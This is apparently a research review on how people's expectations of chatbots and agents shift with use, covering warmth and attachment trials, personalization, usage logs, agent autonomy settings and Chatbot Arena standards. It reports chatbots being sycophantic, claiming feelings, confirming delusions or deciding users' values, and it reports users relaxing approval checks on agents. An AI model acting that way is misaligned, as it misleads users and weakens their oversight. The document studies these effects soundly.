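The researchers steered the chatbots rather than telling them to be warm or cold, because a user can undo such an instruction by asking for a different style. When they simulated such requests, instructed chatbots shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while chatbots steered with a dose of 1.5 in either direction shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

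However, the vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of doses, but the warmer chatbots probably still agreed with people more, so the effects of warmth and agreement are hard to separate.

### Enjoyment faded while attachment grew

The paper mostly compares the two warm versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so about half of the change came from people finding a chatbot that didn't try to befriend them more engaging over time. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month.

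Very warm replies put some people off. The dose of 0.5 was the most engaging, and it also produced the most attachment.

Attachment changed differently from enjoyment. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, people with a warm chatbot were 6 points sadder. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Yet people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and this decline was also faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, seen in addiction research, where people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

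Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. The question was still only about that week's conversations, but some people were probably reporting sadness about the end of a month-long routine. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the growth in attachment.

At the individual level, the researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would add one person to this group. Their main analysis counted any rise or fall, however small, so most of these people may not have been seriously dependent on the AI. The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health over the month.

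### Friend, tool or conscious being

On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people placed the warm versions of the AI about 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones, one of the largest effects in the study. Emotional conversations moved ratings 6 points in the same direction, and a chatbot with memory moved them 3 points. These views formed within the first week and then stayed about the same. On average, people still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend.

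At the end of the month, the researchers asked about AI assistants in general. People who had used a warm version rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems. Emotional conversations and memory each added about 5 points. The researchers also asked whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, is aware of itself and can feel pleased or upset. The warm versions raised belief in this by 5 points, though most people still didn't believe it.

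These people changed their minds about AI in general after talking to one chatbot. The warmth of its replies may not have been the only reason, because the replies also included claims to have feelings and lived experience. Someone who reads such claims every weekday for a month is getting evidence that AI is conscious, but it is poor evidence because the researchers had trained the vector to produce those claims.

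Kirk and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in the future. The effects on their answers and on belief in AI consciousness appeared only in the four-week trial.

| Difference on a 100-point scale | Four weeks of conversations | One session, about a month earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, warm versus cold chatbot | +5.8 | +1.3 |
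| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, emotional versus political subjects | +7.5 | +2.7 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious, warm versus cold chatbot | +4.9 | +0.9 |

The differences after one session could all be due to chance. One session could still have had a brief effect that wore off before people answered a month later. The researchers recruited for the long and short trials from the same pool but didn't assign people between them at random, so comparisons between the two trials are less reliable than comparisons within each.

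Wanting companionship from AI is different from thinking that AI ought to provide it. Kirk and colleagues asked about norms, such as whether it is acceptable for an AI to express emotions, but only before the conversations began, to separate enthusiasts from skeptics. The trial therefore can't show whether a month with a warm chatbot changed people's views on how AI should behave.

### Why first impressions mislead training

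Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when warmth appeals most. In this trial, warmth's advantage in engagement was nearly three times as large on the first day as it was a month later, so a developer who relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated its lasting effect.

People still found the warm versions a little more engaging at the end, so early ratings exaggerated their preference but didn't reverse it. The exaggeration can still lead a developer to the wrong decision if adding warmth means giving up something else. Suppose that making a chatbot warmer also makes it less accurate, and that users would consider the lost accuracy worth 6 points of engagement. After subtracting those 6 points, the warm version would be 5 points ahead on the first day but 2 points behind after a month.

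Commercial chatbots seem to be getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale. The typical model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.3, not far from the 0.5 that produced the most attachment in the trial.

Training on first impressions could have caused this trend. In *PRISM-X*, a single round of training on user ratings made a model more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. But companies also deliberately give their chatbots a personality, and the trend doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

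Collecting ratings after a month would remove the effect of novelty, but by then the AI would have changed the people giving the ratings, as in Carroll and colleagues' examples. In this trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people want more companionship from AI.

### What personalization adds

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot influences people more when it has more information about them. The researchers randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a long questionnaire. For five days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting advice from the chatbot on an assigned topic about relationships, such as setting boundaries.

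In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. They also reported deeper conversations and became more willing to take its advice. People clearly noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot, or see it as more competent or useful, any faster. It also didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance.

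Participants whose chatbot remembered them shared more pieces of personal information as the days passed, and the number grew faster than in the group without personalization. But they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did, so questionnaires alone would not have shown this difference.

On the first day, both groups with personalized chatbots were less willing to take advice than the group whose chatbot wasn't personalized. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That could explain the result for the chatbot with the questionnaire profile, but the one with memory had nothing to remember yet. The researchers also point out that both personalized chatbots had instructions on how to personalize their replies, and those instructions may have caused the difference.

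Akbulut and colleagues also measured norms before and after the five days. Participants became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Views on sharing intimate information with an AI changed most, by 0.74 points, and views on seeking advice changed least, by 0.17 points. Personalization slightly reduced some of these changes. Afterwards, both personalized groups were less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the group without personalization, and the group with memory was also less accepting of seeking care from them.

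This is some of the most direct evidence that people's norms about AI can change with use, but it has two limits. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we don't know how much their answers would have changed if they had filled in the survey twice without using one. The questions were also about what is acceptable for people to do with chatbots, not how well chatbots ought to behave. Someone can become more comfortable confiding in an AI without becoming more tolerant of its mistakes.

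People who notice that a chatbot has adapted to them may also misunderstand how it did so. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, point out that an AI companion usually adapts to a user through stored notes and past messages, which the system gives to the model along with each new message. The underlying model is the same for other users. If a traveler's chatbot stops suggesting early flights, the only reason may be a line in a file that reads "dislikes mornings", and the adaptation would be gone if she opened a new account. She is right that the chatbot has adapted to her, but she may wrongly conclude that it has come to know and care about her as a friend would.

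Fabes and colleagues argue this without presenting new data. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people can also see adaptation where there is none. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those given a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those given a cold one.

### Carrying expectations to a new chatbot

People who already have an AI companion bring expectations from it to the next AI they use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai about their own companions. It then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot, whose instructions were little more than to be a companion and keep its replies short. The study had no comparison group, so it was not a randomised trial.

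People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly. In the first week, average ratings of the two were close on many measures. In the second week, the new chatbot's ratings fell further below the companion's on 16 of 22 measures, and from the third week the gap began to narrow. For example, people rated the new chatbot 0.13 points less humanlike than their own companion in the first week, 0.67 points less in the second and 0.27 points less in the fourth. People may have first judged the new chatbot by their own companion, then noticed how it differed, and then grown used to it.

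Some of the recovery could also have come from dissatisfied people leaving the study. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that less engaged participants were more likely to quit, and participation fell from 110 people in the first week to 95 in the second and 84 in the fourth. But dropouts probably don't explain all of the recovery. By a rough calculation, the 11 people who left after the second week would have had to rate the chatbot about 3.5 points less humanlike than everyone else did to account for the whole recovery on that measure.

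The researchers also estimate that the new chatbot would match people's own companions after five to eight sessions on most of the measures that were converging. This estimate is much less certain, because it comes from extending a curve fitted to only four weekly ratings.

### Paid participants and assigned conversations

Payment keeps people in a trial who might otherwise stop using the AI. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who started talking to the chatbot reached the final session, and people were no more likely to leave one version than another, so the fall in engagement can't be due to who left. A company might not see the same fall in its own ratings, because bored users would leave. Without payment, some of the people whose beliefs changed over the month might also have quit after a few days.

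These trials are also limited because participants didn't choose which AI to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. AI support got better ratings than human support only among people who had chosen AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one in future, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. Trials that assign people to an AI may therefore underestimate how much willing users enjoy it, but still detect a change in what people want.

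Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who talked to an AI for about five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This result fits the four-week trial, where random assignment to emotional subjects raised interest in AI companionship by 7.5 points.

Most of these results rely on self-reports. As a check, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but people who used warm versions of the AI weren't significantly more likely to do so than people who used cold ones. This is stronger evidence that repeated use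 builds attachment than that warmth does.

Few trials compare using an AI with not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games. Overall, talking to Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more, but the researchers didn't control how humanlike it seemed to each person. They first asked how humanlike it seemed after a week of use, so they couldn't measure how that perception had changed since the beginning.

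### Whether habits with AI carry over to people

Using AI for a long time might also change how people treat each other. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the term "norm leakage" for habits of communication that people form with AI and then carry over to other people. A chatbot follows curt orders without taking offense, so someone who gives it dozens a day may become less patient with colleagues who expect politeness or disagree with her. The researchers think sycophancy makes this more likely, because a sycophantic AI rarely disagrees with its users.

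The evidence for norm leakage is thin. Some of the clearest comes from experiments in which 1,261 people talked to GPT-4, believing it to be either an AI or a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI made more demands and were less positive. Afterward, they judged a stranger's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 59% of this group would be harsher than the average person in the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The experiments were short and don't show whether the harshness lasted.

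The longer trials give mixed evidence. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, five days of advice from a chatbot left people less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile. But that study had no group without AI. The trial by Guingrich and Graziano, which had one, found no overall harm to people's relationships after three weeks, but it didn't test whether participants became ruder or more demanding. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in everyday life. They add that good habits could also carry over if a chatbot consistently models patience and politeness.

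## Records of real use: habits and the freedom people give AI agents

Most people in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. Usage records show how people use AI when nobody has asked them to.

### Newcomers who look like a trend

For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months so they could track each person from near the beginning. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the same pool of recent users to see how use changed overall.

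Overall, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, text generation rose from 6% to 12%, and people sent about one and a half times as many messages per conversation. This may be because people were learning to do more with the chatbot.

But individual users hardly changed as they kept using the chatbot: their sentences became 6–10% longer, and they completed at most 2% more of their tasks. Moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, the opposite of the overall trend. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, because people who joined later already used the chatbot differently when they started.

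This is a composition effect, in which an average changes because different people are in the group. Suppose 100 travelers use a chatbot in April, and each of them checks 80% of the closing times it gives. By September they still check 80%, but another 100 people have joined who check only 40%. The average has fallen to 60%, and the company might conclude that its users have become complacent. A composition effect can also hide a real change. If the first 100 had dropped to 60% and the newcomers checked everything, the average would still be 80%.

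*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found something similar on an online practice platform. The 733 users who joined before AI was widely available didn't move toward a practice style associated with AI prompts when ChatGPT came out. People who joined after AI became common arrived with different habits.

Among Copilot users, too, those who used it on 26 or more days wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than occasional users, even in their early conversations. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals over time. Comparing experienced users with beginners could therefore greatly overstate how much people learn through use.

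The measures were fairly crude. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who judged a sample themselves agreed only 62% of the time. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. More importantly, someone who stops minding wrong answers may go on asking the same questions in the same words. Stable habits are therefore evidence that people didn't learn much, but they don't rule out that people's standards fell.

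### How quickly people settle on a way of asking

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studies how people word their requests. It uses 139,535 conversations that 7,955 people had between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote.

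The researchers divided each opening message into the task, such as writing a template email, and the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". A language model turned each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. If a person's new wording was far enough from all her earlier wordings, it counted as a new type, and they counted types of task in the same way. For the 2,032 long-term users, the average totals after n conversations closely followed two formulas:

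types of task ≈ 0.645n + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

This gives about 4 types of task and 2 types of wording after 5 conversations, and about 14 types of task but only 3 or 4 types of wording after 20. So people kept bringing new tasks to the chatbot while mostly reusing a few ways of asking. Different people settled on different ways, which suggests that experience wasn't leading everyone to a single best method.

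People also tended to keep using words from their early conversations. Among users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations, 29% of later requests contained it, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases tested, later use was 6 to 49 times as common among people who had used them early. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as path dependence, meaning that small early choices shape what people do much later.

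A simpler explanation is that polite people say "please" in both their early and later conversations. The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each person their own baseline tendency to use a word. But the model assumes that these baselines are unrelated to what people wrote early on, which would be false if the simpler explanation is right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, so the records show that wording is stable but not that the first few conversations made it so.

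WildChat is also an unusual source. Hicke and Tomlinson analyzed it too and found that its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat identifies people only by their internet addresses, so it can count two people as one or one person as two. Still, the two studies used different data and measured different habits, and both found that people change their habits little.

This may be partly because chatbots are so accommodating. Zhu and colleagues point out that a clumsy request usually gets a decent answer, so people have little reason to try another wording and no sign that a better answer was available. If so, an AI that adapts to people can lead them to adapt less to it. The people who adapted their prompts in Jahani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had a target picture to compare with each attempt.

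Switching to a new model can change these habits. When 246 WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first few requests to GPT-4 differed clearly from their last few to GPT-3.5, by about as much as a beginner's requests differ from each other. These users chose to switch, so they may have been more willing to experiment than most.

### Letting an agent work without approval

People seem to change how they supervise AI agents more than they change their wording. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. When Anthropic collected its data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting.

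According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

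Anthropic thinks experienced users trust the agent more, so they let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of checking each step in advance. The trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to catch mistakes afterward.

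The effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of better models, because a user's 750th session comes months after her tenth and she may be using a newer model by then. If she gives a better agent more freedom, she may have updated her predictive expectation without becoming more willing to put up with errors.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it looks. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt it. Suppose people interrupt in 1% of turns with approvals on and 21% with them off, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If the share of sessions without approvals goes from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, even if nobody supervises more closely. But this shift can explain the whole rise only if people interrupt far more often with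 approvals off, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users may also have grown tired of reading requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review of actions the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, citing users' approval of 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many people were approving by reflex. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were still exercising some judgment.

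The Copilot results suggest another explanation, that people who keep using the tool differ from those who stop. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always turn approvals off and 80 never do. Ten of the first group and 15 of the second go on to complete 750 sessions. The share working without approvals has then risen from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic's published curve pools everyone at a given level of experience, so it can't rule this out. The company can link a user's sessions, so it could test this explanation by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

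Even if individuals did change, they may not have done so gradually. Anthropic describes the smooth rise as a sign that trust builds steadily, but the average can also rise smoothly when people each change a setting once, at different times. Suppose 80 of 100 users begin with approvals on, and 20 of them eventually turn approvals off for good. The average climbs from 20% to 40%, even if nobody's trust grew gradually. Some of those 20 may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start and taken a while to find the setting.

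A growing user base may also affect how long the agent's turns last. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes or slightly less to at least 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. The longest turns then got somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic thinks the new users may be part of the reason. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

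### How habits can last while supervision changes

If the rise in unsupervised work comes mostly from which users stay, it doesn't conflict with the studies of habits, because heavy users would have been different from the start, as they were on Copilot.

But both findings could also describe real behavior by the same people. Wording a request the usual way takes a chatbot user almost no effort, while approving every action takes up a programmer's time and attention all day. She therefore has a much stronger reason to change, and can do it with one setting. The new arrangement can then become as stable a habit as the way she words requests. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they also get far more practice than most people get with a chatbot.

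The studies also measured different things. Neither Hicke and Tomlinson nor Zhu and colleagues measured how much people trusted or checked the answers, and Anthropic's study didn't measure how people worded their requests. A user could keep wording requests the same way while checking less and less of an agent's work.

The habit studies provide stronger evidence about individuals because they followed the same people over time. Anthropic's figures show that experienced users give the agent more freedom, but not how much of that freedom the same people would have given it in their first week.

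The change of default matters more if habits form early. Until August 2026, someone had to choose to let Claude Code work without asking. New users now give it that freedom unless they change the settings, and they may come to see this as normal without ever having approved actions one by one. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users' clicks helped to change the product, which may now shape what new users expect. The new default will also make it harder to tell from usage records how much people trust the agent, because people don't need to trust it to leave the setting alone.

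### Conversations that could distort a person's judgment

People can depend on a chatbot to decide what they should believe or value, which is different from giving an agent more freedom. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

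They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They had a language model grade that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

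| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents facts | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user treats the chatbot's moral judgment as superior to her own | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

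These are rough estimates. In a check on 50 conversations, the model's grades matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't fit their values, which they often regretted.

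This kind of approval could mislead training, but it doesn't prove that users preferred the distortion itself, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it score sets of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common.

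In the rated conversations, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. This may again be partly because the mix of rated conversations changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people have less reason to complain, so troubling conversations can become a larger share of those rated. People may also have grown more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, as participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial did within days. A shift toward personal subjects can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest subjects.

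Talking to an AI can change a person's values without distorting them. Sharma and colleagues distinguish change from distortion by who does the judging. In one of their examples, a user wonders whether to leave a partner who doesn't share her hobbies, and the chatbot asks what matters to her in the relationship. They don't count this as distortion, even if she changes her mind. They also don't count it as distortion when the chatbot sets out several points of view or reassures someone in a crisis.

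In another example, a student wants to study art, but his parents want him to study engineering. The chatbot tells him his parents are right and he should listen to them. The researchers rate this single answer as moderate potential for distortion, because the chatbot has confidently decided a question of values that will affect his whole life. A case becomes severe when a user keeps letting the chatbot decide such questions or says they trust its judgment more than their own. If the user argues back, the researchers treat it as a sign that they are working out their own view.

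This gives a workable way to distinguish a welcome nudge to exercise from a conversion to conspiracy theories, which Carroll and colleagues' mathematics couldn't do from the rewards alone. But the test measures how a person reached a judgment, not whether her values changed. It would therefore flag someone who asks for a verdict and gets one she has always agreed with, and it could miss a chatbot that leads someone to a conclusion through gentle questions. And because the model graded each conversation separately, a user who brought the chatbot one small moral question a day for a year might never appear in the counts.

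## Whether people's standards for AI rise or fall over time

To find out whether people's standards for AI are changing, researchers need many people to judge an unchanged AI over a long period without knowing which AI it is. The website Chatbot Arena happened to collect such judgments. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Many of the models were frozen, either because they were dated versions that companies had promised not to change or because their parameters were fixed and public.

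*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of frozen models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, a fast rise for a share that averaged 17.1% over the period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that got at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

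The traveler who accepts wrong closing times may have lowered her acceptance threshold. These votes suggest that voters raised theirs, at least for the general quality of answers. The models on the site improved: a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time in August 2024, compared with 19.4% at the start, because harsher judging roughly offset the effect of better answers.

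### How a vote becomes a rejection

Chen and colleagues use a simple model of a vote. Let q_a and q_b be the quality that a voter sees in the two answers, and let r be her acceptance threshold. She votes "both are bad" if

max(q_a, q_b) < r.

Suppose she would score the answers 60 and 50. With a threshold of 55, she picks the first. If her threshold rises to 65, she rejects both. But she would also reject both if her threshold stayed at 55 and she noticed a mistake that lowered the first answer's score to 52. Chen and colleagues call her pickier in either case, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from the votes whether her threshold rose or she read more closely. The answers may also have gotten worse, perhaps because she asked a harder question. They spend most of their analysis trying to rule this out.

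Voters can choose the better of two answers without deciding whether either is good enough, so their choices help show whether they became careless. If they had, the stronger model's share of wins would have moved toward 50%. In 2024 the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and this share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The results for 2023 are less reassuring, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points before leveling off around December. Few people voted in those months, and the site had only a small set of early models.

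### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Chen and colleagues tested the main alternatives by repeating their analysis on different votes or with different adjustments.

| Possible cause | Test | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder questions | Adjust for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Use only easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
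| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compare votes only within periods between page changes | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Harsher people joining | Follow the same voters over time | 1.90 |
| Harsher people joining | Compare the same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise appears in every test, but three details make its exact size uncertain. First, the public records contain no prompts or answers, only labels such as whether a prompt involved code or needed specialist knowledge, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. By one standard calculation, the unmeasured features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. That figure falls to about 3 if a full description of the prompts could explain 10%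 of the variation in votes, instead of the 2.6% the calculation assumes.

Second, only 8 of the 40 frozen models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable answer length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by about 6% a month, although its parameters never changed. Either people were asking it different things or the settings for running it had changed. The rise is smaller among the stable models, at 1.16 points a month, though those pairs also cover a different mix of models and dates.

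Third, some of the rise came suddenly. On August 7, 2024, traffic surged and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by almost 9 points, as much as the average trend adds in five months. People don't usually change their standards overnight, so the jump probably came from a change in who was voting or what they were asking. Without the final week, the rise is 1.56 points a month. A range of 1 to 2 points a month seems safer than a single estimate.

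The best evidence that the judges themselves changed comes from the results for individual voters on Chatbot Arena. Individual results matter because newcomers can create a trend even when individuals barely change, as usage records from Copilot showed. Among the 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. First-time voters also cast more of these votes the later they arrived, by 1.25 points for each month. However, the records identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and a new colleague with high standards would look like an existing voter becoming pickier.

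### Adaptation to better AI

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to this theory, people judge something against a reference point that combines everything similar they have experienced. Suppose a traveler has used two chatbots, which she would score 50 and 60, and her reference point is the average, 55. The second chatbot seems good. She then tries one that she would score 80, which raises the average to about 63, and the second chatbot now seems poor although it hasn't changed. Meirovich and Little described the same effect with airbags.

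The theory can also explain why people who joined later were harsher from their first vote, since they had probably used better AI elsewhere. And it predicts that after dozens of experiences, one more will hardly move the reference point. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make a person harsher in the next, which they could test because the site chose which models people saw.

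But people would also show no reaction to a single strong model if contact with better AI had nothing to do with the trend. Nobody recorded which other chatbots the voters used. The average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line over time, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public skepticism about AI. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this directly by giving people either stronger or weaker AI for a while and then having them all rate the same saved answers.

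Voters on Chatbot Arena are also unusual in that they compare chatbots in their free time. They lose nothing by rejecting an answer, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot at work may have to accept a mediocre one. The records end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have continued to rise with the much better models released since then.

### How to correct for rising standards

A company could easily mistake rising standards for a fault in its product. Of the 18 frozen models with the most votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so a company tracking each one separately would conclude that 17 unchanged models had got worse. Users who complain that a familiar AI has got worse after an update may be right, but their complaints alone aren't enough to show it.

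For each of the 18 frozen models, Chen and colleagues measured how much harsher people had become toward pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted that from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A frozen model can provide a similar check for a company's chatbot. Suppose users reject the chatbot 15% of the time one year and 25% the next, while rejections of the frozen model go from 15% to 22%. Then 7 of the 10 points come from something that affects both, and 3 are specific to the chatbot.

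This correction works for any cause that affects all models at once, including harder questions, so its success doesn't show that the judges were responsible. It can also remove changes that matter. If people's needs really have grown, a company should want to know that its unchanged product no longer meets them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results both with and without the correction.

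Rising standards also affect training on old ratings. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of an older model's answers in 2023 but, with higher standards, to only 75% of a newer model's better answers in 2024. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings could learn to score the older style higher, even though most people would choose the newer answers if they saw both. Standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem because it mostly uses comparisons between answers, and those comparisons stayed steady in 2024. The problem matters more for methods that learn from reactions to one answer at a time, like the simulated thumbs-up in Williams and colleagues' experiments or the hearts on Meta's chatbot.

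### Judgments that vary without a clear direction

People often give different answers when they judge the same thing twice, even if their standards haven't changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate two sets of seven research ideas, about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each set came from an AI. The seventh came from humans and was the same in both sets, but the researchers didn't know it was repeated.

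On average, the researchers rated the repeated idea 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference wasn't statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01), so it isn't good evidence of drift, despite the paper's title. If the difference was real, the researchers had become more lenient, unlike the voters on Chatbot Arena.

The stronger finding is that individual ratings were unstable. Their reliability was about 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. A person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that her opinion had changed. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities was more stable and didn't change significantly.

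Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune the system that chose which AI ideas to show. The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but this gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. They conclude that tuning an AI to ratings from a single moment produces gains that don't last. They may be right, but the correction relies on each person's two ratings of a single idea, which are unreliable, so it adds a lot of noise. The corrected result was a loss of 0.16 points, but its confidence interval extends to a gain of 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a real improvement.

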